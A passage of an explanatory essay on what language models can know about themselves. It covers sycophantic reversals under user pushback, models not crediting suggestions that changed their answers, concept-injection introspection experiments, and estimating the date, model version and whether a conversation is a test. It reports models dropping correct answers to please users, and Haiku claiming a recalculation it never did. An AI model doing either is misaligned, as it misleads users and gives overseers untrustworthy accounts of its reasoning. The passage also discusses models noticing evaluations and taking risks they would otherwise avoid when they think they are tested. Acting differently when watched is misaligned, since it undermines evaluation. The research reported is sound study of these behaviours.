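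A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's repeated answers had been nearly evenly split than on those where they had all agreed. Wu also reported that models accepted false choices more often when their preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotators. That is a poor measure of a model's own doubt, which repeated sampling measures more directly.

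Moral scenarios can't show whether a change of mind was an improvement, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems in which the model tracks two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation when pressured. It showed its work in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under most polite wordings, and the great majority of the recalculated answers were right. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would miss this difference between the models.

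In one reply, Haiku said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, incorrect value. As in o3's story about SymPy, the model backed up a claim with a check it probably never made. But Haiku's claimed check supported the user's opinion against the model's own correct answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) lists similar faults in the reasoning models write before making a biased choice, including weak excuses and hypothetical fears.

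Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) were also easier to mislead than to correct. Under pushback, they dropped right answers 42% and 43% of the time but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, because a question has more wrong answers than right ones and pushback doesn't indicate which answer is right.

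Written reasoning can make a model less likely to abandon an answer, even a wrong one. Huang and Zhang planted a complete worked solution as Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer. When the solution was correct, pressure raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave only the result. A solution with an error in one step also protected its wrong answer when the user disputed it, though less well. Sonnet still corrected the faulty solution in 57% and 38% of its replies to the two disputes, while it abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. These effects are tentative because the protection of correct solutions was not clear on a new set of problems.

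When a user's suggestion changes a model's answer, the model seldom reports it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models factual questions with a user's suggested answer, then asked again four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They told each model to end its response by naming any supplied information its answer relied on. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

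A model may fail to credit the user's suggestion without hiding anything, because it sees only the version of the question that contains the suggestion and would have to infer what it would have answered otherwise. This explanation is weaker in Wu's experiment, where the model's first answer is visible above the user's objection, so the model can see that its answer changed after the objection.

The model's confidence may not reveal the change either. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that when models abandoned a correct answer under pressure, the average probability of the new answer rose from 0.06 to 0.92. Stated confidence may be no more helpful, since Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

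## Tests of whether models can observe their own internal states

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One computational path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. But when someone asks Claude how it found the answer, it describes the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1.

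Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations but learns to do arithmetic without such a guide, so it develops its own method. If so, Claude's answer would resemble the explanations Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people give, which draw on a general theory of how such things are done. In a harder case, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, and Anthropic found no sign that it had done so. This second finding is less certain because the tools capture only a fraction of what the network computes, even on short prompts.

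These examples leave open whether models can sometimes observe their own states. Conversation can't settle the question, because a model trained on many human descriptions of introspection can write a convincing one whether or not it is true. Researchers have therefore started to change a model's internal activity and check whether its answers about itself change too.

### Four conditions for introspection

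In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey set four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective.

A model's description of its internal state must first be *accurate*. Claude's account of how it does addition is not. The description must also be *grounded*, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would change if the state did. When a model says it is a transformer (the standard design for language models), the description is accurate but may not be grounded, since the model may have learned the sentence in training without examining anything.

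*Internality* requires that the causal path run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. If a model notices that it keeps mentioning the sea and concludes that something is pushing it towards that topic, it has inferred this from its own text, as any reader could.

The last condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Lindsey requires that a model represent being in a state before it reports that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin its reply with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but it fails this condition because the model registered nothing about its own state before answering.

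Lindsey's evidence for such representations is indirect. The experiments use questions that the model can't answer from the altered state alone. A pattern for "love" may make the word "love" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to answering "yes" to "Do you notice an unexpected thought?"

Internality is closely related to privileged access. Lindsey favors a definition of introspection by Song and colleagues that is based on this access. Under their definition, a model introspects if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge could with the same amount of computation.

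### Concept injection

Concept injection gives the experimenter a fact about the model's internal state that appears nowhere in the text. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread and recorded the activity of one layer just before the reply began. Subtracting the average activity for the same request about other words leaves a list of numbers, called a concept vector:

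v = activity for "bread" − average activity for other words

The test prompt then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the layer's activity, from just before the question to the end of the reply:

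new activity = old activity + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges each reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, name the right concept, and make the claim *before* it mentions the concept. The last rule protects internality, because if the concept came first, the tested model could infer the injection from its own odd choice of words.

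Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials on 50 randomly chosen words. When Lindsey injected "dust", for instance, it reported a sense of dust that felt "artificially prominent in my processing". The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

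The 20% rate is a best case, measured with injections at the most effective layer (about two thirds of the way through the network) and a well-chosen strength. The model mostly failed to report weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it, so that it might describe a speck of dust as if it were really there. Sometimes the injection affected the wording of a denial, as when Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In some trials with later layers, the model denied having an injected thought, used the word by accident, and only then reported the thought. The scoring rules count these trials as failures.

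A model might claim to detect an injected concept, such as bread, only because the vector makes it likely to talk about that concept and answering "yes" is the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the setup to the model mattered more than this change. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

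Even a reply that correctly identifies the injected concept may be largely invented. The experiment can confirm that an injection took place and which concept it involved, but not that the dust felt "artificially prominent" to the model.

### The word "bread"

In another experiment, Lindsey investigated how a model recognizes that text in its turn was inserted rather than written by the model. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognized such insertions only some of the time.

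Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's turn as its answer. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

A model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could work out from the sentence what it would have said and find that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could use the activity left over from processing the sentence, which already contains a prediction of the next word. To test which it does, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the model's activity on the sentence preceding the inserted word. The text stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the text should still have disowned the word.

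Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the published "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. In a second example, with a different word, the invented reason was more plausible and the model stated it confidently.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, counting how often the model called its answer an accident. Injecting the matching concept lowered this rate significantly at layers slightly past the middle of the network. Several controls support the interpretation. In one, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In another, Lindsey injected the matching concept after the inserted word, on the line asking whether the model had meant it, which did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also measured whether the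 model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read.

The layer two thirds of the way through the model, which worked best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect in this test. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general faculty that observes everything.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 uses an internal record to judge its own words. But after the injection, the same record led it to conclude falsely that it had chosen "bread", and it confabulated a reason. Johansson's participants similarly explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. In both cases, the experimenter had altered the evidence.

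The record is also limited even without tampering, because it contains what the model was likely to say, which can differ from what it said. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. If a model gives "bread" a 1% chance and happens to pick it, a check of this kind would presumably misclassify "bread" as a word the model didn't produce.

### Detecting that something is odd

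The simplest objection to the injected-thought results is that disturbing a network may just make it answer "yes" more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Victor Godet on the open model Mistral-22B. In that test, injection pushed the model towards "yes" about as strongly when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions whose answer is normally no.

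*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stricter controls on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, including absurd questions that resembled the original prompt. At one setting, Qwen said it felt as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. A bias toward answering yes therefore explains much of the result. But at some layers, the rate of yes answers was higher for the real question than for any control, and neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without an injection (30 for one model and 50 for the other).

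What the models failed to do reliably was say what the thought was. Across 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's best figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. (These rates exclude garbled replies.)

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected content, their errors should have resembled it, such as "milk" for "butter". Qwen may treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when told to name one. Lindsey had similarly found that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant"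 when nothing had been injected.

Three further experiments separate detecting a thought from naming it. Lederman and Mahowald first replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word. This visible hint raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Next, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but at the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Finally, they found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer.

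They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. A correct guess mostly comes from the continuing injection, which makes the model likely to say the word eventually. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which an invented explanation follows a real signal. Lindsey had also found the naming unsurprising and thought the detection needed explaining. Their conclusion still makes Opus 4.1's 20% success rate harder to interpret, because a trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept.

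Gemini 3's dispute about the year may have had the same two parts. Articles from late 2025 could have produced unusual activity in a network whose training text ended earlier, and the model could then have supplied "signs of forgery" as the cause, as Qwen supplied "apple". Nobody has tested this. If so, the model correctly detected something unusual and confabulated only the explanation.

### Whether an alarm counts as introspection

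In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for a test of introspection. The test must require privileged access, and the model's report must come from *second-order* computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. Reliable detection is therefore not enough. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall level of activity passes a threshold. The rule would detect many injections correctly without representing anything as a state of its own.

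Some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, models saw sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label computed from their own internal activity, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. They did well, which suggested they could detect that activity. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the sentences as they enter the network, before any processing, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common answer. The models had probably learned to sort the sentences by meaning.

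The same criticism applies to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a fact against contrary evidence in the prompt. A classifier that was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this as well or better. Its input contained no sign of a conflict, but it may have used how common the names are, which affects how well models remember facts about them.

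Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that the test has only two kinds of trial, normal and altered, so "my activity was altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A correct answer therefore can't show which of them the model detected.

The researchers added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They did not alter the model's internal activity. When the only available answers were that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama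 performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an internal change, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also detected injections in the simpler test but failed the one with three answers.

The first of these results only slightly weakens the case for introspection. A prompt that declares a model obsessed with bread does make its internal activity represent bread, so "injected thought" is a reasonable answer if the only other option is "nothing". The failure with three choices is more serious, because the models could read the prompt and still couldn't tell its effect from a change made directly to their internals. But they failed to identify the *source* of an unusual state, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection,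 but they don't claim that the models lack it. They couldn't test the Claude models, whose internals only Anthropic can access.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They argue that detecting an internally caused change is introspective under Lindsey's conditions if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. The two sides mostly agree about what the models do but disagree about what should count as introspection. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a user who wants to know why a model holds a belief about itself, because detecting an anomaly doesn't explain the belief.

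### How the alarm works

Some of the dispute is about mechanism, which researchers can study directly in open models. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. They looked for *features*, recurring patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and often label.

The researchers found two groups of features. *Gate* features push the model to answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. *Evidence carriers*, in earlier layers, respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small effect. Some relate to the injected concept, such as those for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to more general features of text, such as interjections. When enough carriers are active,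 they turn off the gates, and the model no longer gives its default "No".

To test whether the gates cause the answer, the researchers set them back to their normal activity during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also measured how often the model could name the concept when they started its reply with a claim to have detected one. That rate fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This different kind of evidence supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting a concept and naming it.

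The arrangement resembles one that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for questions about people. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and a feature for familiar names switches it off. When the researchers artificially activated that feature, Claude asserted that an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays chess. The feature also sometimes activates when it shouldn't without intervention, and the model then confabulates.

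A simple bias towards answering "yes" explains these results poorly. If detection depended on a single direction that pushed the model towards "yes", reversing a vector that triggers detection should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

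The ability to answer correctly can be traced to a stage of training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers then tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it could not distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. It first did so after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't work, so the ability seems to depend on the contrast between the two answers. Nobody intended this training to teach introspection, and the researchers don't know why it has this effect.

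Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. The researchers suspected that learning to refuse certain requests during post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal of the injection.

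Macar and colleagues have shown that models have a fairly complicated mechanism for detecting anomalies in their internal states. This mechanism doesn't meet the requirement for second-order computation, but Singh and colleagues accept it as a first step.

Zou and colleagues tried to remove several weaknesses of the yes-or-no test. They showed a model ten labeled words or word pieces, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed (chance was 10%). They read the answer from the probabilities of the first word of the reply, so the model had no text of its own to draw on and no second model had to judge the result.

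| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Llama also reported a change in more than a third of the trials that had none. But a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help a model pick out one position among ten. Random disturbances of the same size produced accuracy below chance, so the models weren't responding to size alone.

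The answer depended on two small sets of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One set of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a position, and another set of one or two heads influences which position it reports. Zou and colleagues fed the first set activity from an injection at one position and the second set activity from an injection at another. The models named the second set's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first set's in 3% to 5%. The report could also be suppressed while the information about location was still present, so a model may contain information about its own state and still answer "none".

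In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that such a task may require little. They injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and compared how often OLMo 3 32B and a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified the right sentence. Very early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

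A disturbance therefore leaves an easily read trace, partly because of how these networks pass information along, and the model learns in pre-training to use such a trace in its answer. Rubin and colleagues argue that success at this task does not necessarily imply broader access to the model's own computation, such as the ability to explain its reasoning. They also injected a signal four times as large as the activity it disturbed. When they injected it at the same strength a few layers later, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%. Claude's internal activity when it adds 36 and 59 is unlikely to be as easy to detect.

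### What a present state reveals about the past

All these experiments concern activity present while the model answers, whereas questions about a model's training concern past events that shaped its weights. One experiment comes closer to those questions by testing whether a model can report a lasting effect of its training.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to fixed weights on five attributes such as price and noise. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to report the weights.

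Early in this training, the model already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. To test whether the accurate reports were also grounded, they built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and measured which parts of the fine-tuning mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the models that reported accurately (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08), which suggests that their choices and reports had a common cause.

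Training can therefore give a model a preference that it later reports correctly without ever having read a description of it. The model can report the preference because it affects the model's choices, but the date of the training has no comparable effect. Atkinson and colleagues could ask the model how much Samsa minds noise, but nothing in the experiment would let it report the month in which it learned this.

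Even a model that could observe its internal states perfectly might not learn who made it. Kimi K2.5, for example, might correctly report that "I am" leads strongly to "Claude" in its network. That report would accurately describe a false self-model, but it would not reveal that Moonshot trained Kimi. o3 also could not have found out by introspection where its prime number came from, because the activity behind its discarded reasoning was gone.

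Introspection might still supply evidence about the date. A model that could sense its own surprise at an article from 2026 would know that the article doesn't fit its training. But surprise is about as likely if the article is real and the model is out of date as it is if the article is fake. With a made-up 90% for both:

P(real | surprise) / P(fake | surprise) = P(real) / P(fake) × 0.9 / 0.9

The last fraction is 1, so the surprise does not change the odds. To learn anything from the surprise, the model has to combine it with something it can only have learned from text, such as the usual delay between a model's training cutoff and its use.

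## Getting a calibrated estimate of the date, the version and the deployment

A model with no clock and no date in its prompt can still estimate today's date, because developers take a fairly predictable time to release models and to retire them. Suppose a model's knowledge seems to stop in January 2025. With illustrative figures, the estimate goes like this:

- The apparent cutoff is January 2025.
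- Text about the last months before a cutoff is thin, so add 4 months: May 2025.
- Developers need time to train and test the model, so add 8 months until release: January 2026.
- People use the model for 0 to 18 months after that: January 2026 to July 2027.

If the current date is equally likely to fall in any month of the model's service, the central estimate is October 2026. That is 21 months later than the date the model would give if it assumed no time had passed since its knowledge ended.

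### Replacing the guesses with published dates

Developers publish most of the dates needed to check these gaps. Most of the cutoffs and release dates below come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a compilation checked against developers' documentation. It does not rely on a model's answer about its own cutoff where a better source exists. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and similar pages by OpenAI and Google. For the Claude models, the cutoff given is the "reliable" one.

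| Model | Cutoff | Release | Retirement | Months from cutoff to release | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 1, 2024 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 10 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 30, 2024 | November 12, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 13 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 6 | 12 |
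| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | November 24, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 6 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June 17, 2025 | October 16, 2026, or later | 5 | 16 or more |

The average gap between cutoff and release is about 8 months, as in the illustration, and the average time in service is about 16 months. One way to turn the table into an estimate is to combine each of the seven gaps with each of the seven service lives and treat every month of service as equally likely. For a cutoff at the end of January 2025, the middle of the resulting distribution is the end of May 2026, and 90% of it lies between mid-September 2025 and mid-March 2027. The rounded probabilities by year are 20% for 2025, 69% for 2026 and 12% for 2027.

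This central estimate is more than four months earlier than October 2026, mostly because it leaves out the four months for thin data. A model should add those months if it inferred the cutoff from where its knowledge seems to run out, but not if the developer supplied the date. The gap between Anthropic's two published cutoffs shows roughly how large this adjustment should be. The training data ends two months after the reliable cutoff for Opus 4.1, three months after it for Opus 4.5, six months after it for Sonnet 4.5, and in the same month for Fable 5.1.

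The choice of range matters in Karpathy's case. On November 17, 2025, he told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. That date is before the illustrative range begins, so a model that treated the range's start, January 2026, as a hard limit would again have disputed a true date, this time for being too early. The range from the table includes that date. A sensible estimate also leaves some probability outside any range, because the table has only seven models and their dates vary a lot.

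The gap between training cutoff and release varies even more among recent models. It was about two months for Fable 5.1 and almost sixteen months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For GPT-6 Astra, it was just over four months, based on the April 30, 2026 cutoff in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the September 8 launch on Amazon's cloud service in AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model that knows who made it can therefore estimate the date better than one that doesn't.

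The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end. OpenAI plans to shut down one version of GPT-4o mini about 30 months after the date in its name, and says some developers may be able to pay to keep using a model after its shutdown. People can run an open-weight model for as long as they keep the file.

A model whose training text ends in January 2025 couldn't have read any of the release or retirement dates in the table, since they are all later. It could know about older models, such as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 with a cutoff seven months earlier. A developer who wants a better estimate from the model can give it newer figures.

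### Expecting unfamiliar news

In the Bayes' rule example at the start, a model that gave 2% to the true year ended up at only 27% after seeing a news article from that year. Now suppose the model uses the table, so that it gives about 80% to its being 2026 or later, and sees an article dated early 2026. With the same made-up chances of seeing such an article if it is real (0.9) or staged (0.05):

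P(2026 or later | article) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.72 / 0.73 ≈ 99%

The model should also expect the article's content to be unfamiliar. In 16 months there will have been elections, new products and at least a few events that nobody predicted, so a page full of unfamiliar names is roughly what a real page from 2026 should look like.

Some models avoid mistakes about the date by declining to give one. "I can't know today's date" is true if "know" means "be certain", but the model could still estimate it. The model also has to assume some year when it works out someone's age or searches for the latest version of a program, and if it hasn't estimated one, it will probably use the year its training text suggests. A better answer would be "probably 2026, though I can't check, and it could be late 2025 or 2027".

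### Facts in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends adding two clauses to the system instructions of Gemini 3 Flash. One tells it to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." The other gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025. From these the model can infer that at least eleven months have passed since the cutoff. The cutoff won't change, but the year will be wrong from January 1, 2027 unless somebody edits it. Anthropic's prompts avoid this problem by using a slot that software fills with the current date.

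Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, gives a cutoff at the end of May and instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify without search (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026). This instruction would have ruled out Gemini's accusations of forgery. Taken literally, it also treats all unverified claims alike, even though a report that a scheduled election took place is far more likely to be true than a report that it was cancelled. Claude could decline to confirm either report and still say which is more plausible.

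The same prompt handles later news of the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 especially well. It gives the fact and its source, instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, and includes a caveat that things may have changed since, which gives Claude a reason to look for newer information.

Some facts about a model change after its release while the model stays the same, so training before release can't teach them and they can only come from a source like the model's prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7 in its prompt as "the most advanced and intelligent model". By November 9, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) described the same model as "from an earlier generation".

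A prompt can't show that its own contents are true or current. It also doesn't necessarily change what the model associates with the date, as the experiments on OLMo2 showed.

### Clocks, searches and tests of behavior

For most purposes, a clock or a search engine is enough to establish the date, and its result is new each time, unlike a date written into a prompt. But a tool can only help a model that already has a reasonable prior. In Kaufman's traces, Gemini 3 Pro received search results and treated them as simulated.

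Search is much less useful for identifying the version. It can show which models exist and when they came out, but not which one is writing the reply. The software that called the model usually has that information, because an API request includes the model's name. OpenAI's API can also return a model's planned shutdown date, so a developer could tell the model its name and how long it is likely to be in use. A clock or a search can't prove that the model isn't being tested, because a tester can freeze the clock and fake the search results.

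An outsider can also infer facts about a model from its behavior, without asking it about itself. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user worried that GPT-5.5 might secretly be another model because it claimed a cutoff of June 2024. Someone replied that the claim was a hallucination or, more likely, came from a system prompt that stated the date, and advised developers to build software as if the cutoff can't be known. OpenAI publishes a cutoff of December 1, 2025 for GPT-5.5, and June 2024 is the published cutoff of the older GPT-4.1. The user could have investigated further by turning off search and asking about hard-to-predict events from 2025. A run of correct answers would have ruled out a model whose training ended in June 2024.

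Testing what a model knows about recent events sets a lower limit on the date. A model that knows the result of a match in March 2026 can't be running before then, but it could be running a month or five years later. Wrong answers are weaker evidence than right ones, since a model's knowledge of the final months of its training data is patchy. A model's behavior can also show whether it assumes it is in a test, for instance if it takes risks it would otherwise avoid, but not whether the assumption is correct.

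### Asking for reasons and probabilities

In a May 9, 2026 blog post, *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked three models to treat a single conversation as their only sample of the world since their training ended. For every inference, they had to name the evidence, rate their confidence and state whether the inference depended on their being the observer, which is what "anthropic" means in the title. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered in their ordinary web apps, and Opus 4.7 also answered in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

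In the web app, Opus 4.7 had high confidence that its prompt gave the date as May 9, 2026, but only "medium-high" confidence that this was the real date, since a test could use a frozen clock. It said that something like a current headline or a timestamp that nobody could forge would settle the matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro readily accepted the date, although Google DeepMind had found that this model often doubts documents from 2026. The request to treat the conversation as evidence may have helped, but one answer isn't enough to tell.

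Opus 4.7 gave the best example of handling unfamiliar evidence in Claude Code, when it saw that the computer was running Linux 7.0. The latest version it could recall was about 6.13. It gave medium confidence to a real 7.0 release, noting that the head of the project tends to start a new series when the old numbers get unwieldy. It also allowed that the machine might have a customized version, and it proposed checking a second machine or the project's website. It did not dismiss the number as a fake or a typo. However, it underestimated how out of date its memory was. Linux 6.13 came out in January 2025, a year before the model's stated cutoff, and the gap looks like another effect of having little recent training data.

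The confidence ratings were less impressive, because they don't help anyone decide which inferences to check. GPT-5.5 listed 40 inferences and rated 32 of them "very high" (99% or more) and the other eight "high" (90% to 98%). Many only restated the prompt, such as the claim that the environment "asserts" a certain date, which would be true even if the date were wrong.

The models' evidence was not always reliable either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had been told that the user was in or near London, and both mentioned that such estimates can be wrong. Gemini had been told that the user was in Loughborough, a town in the English Midlands. It was 99% confident that the world's location tracking still works, and cited the Loughborough location as part of its evidence. Unless the blogger was traveling, at least one company had the location wrong.

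sphelps points out that there is no direct evidence that the models quoted their system prompts accurately. All of them also received the date, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can estimate it. A researcher could do that by removing the date and asking for a probability for each year. The reasons would show where an estimate goes wrong, for example if the model leaves out the time between training and release. The probabilities themselves would still need checking, because stated confidence often has little to do with accuracy.

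### Which model, and whether it is a test

A model can estimate its version in the same way. The name it learned in training may be wrong, and the version best covered in its training data is probably an older model from the same family. A new model should therefore expect an unfamiliar name in the system prompt. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 overstated this point when it argued that its training data "by definition" couldn't contain its own name. A developer can teach a model its name in post-training.

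The context may still contain conflicting model names even when everyone is honest. According to Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, some questions sent to Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead for safety reasons, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user who selected Fable 5 could then give that name while the prompt names Opus 5. The model can explain this rerouting and say that it is probably Opus 5, that the name comes from its prompt, and that it can't inspect its weights to make sure.

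It is harder for a model to tell whether it is in a test, and a test can overlap with real use. sphelps was a real user of released products who was also running an experiment. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 correctly called the prompt "evaluation-flavored", but the files on the computer could still have been real. A model can know from training that developers run staged tests and that people also use models for ordinary work. It can pick out contrived details in the context, such as a company that behaves like no real company. It can't check from inside the conversation whether anything outside it will be affected.

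The model can report how likely it is that it's being tested and say which details raised that probability. In most cases the estimate shouldn't change what it does. It usually loses little by treating a test as real, but it may delete someone's files if it mistakes a real task for a test. Even a model that thinks there is a 70% chance it's in a test has good reason to act as if the files matter.

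### Scoring the answers

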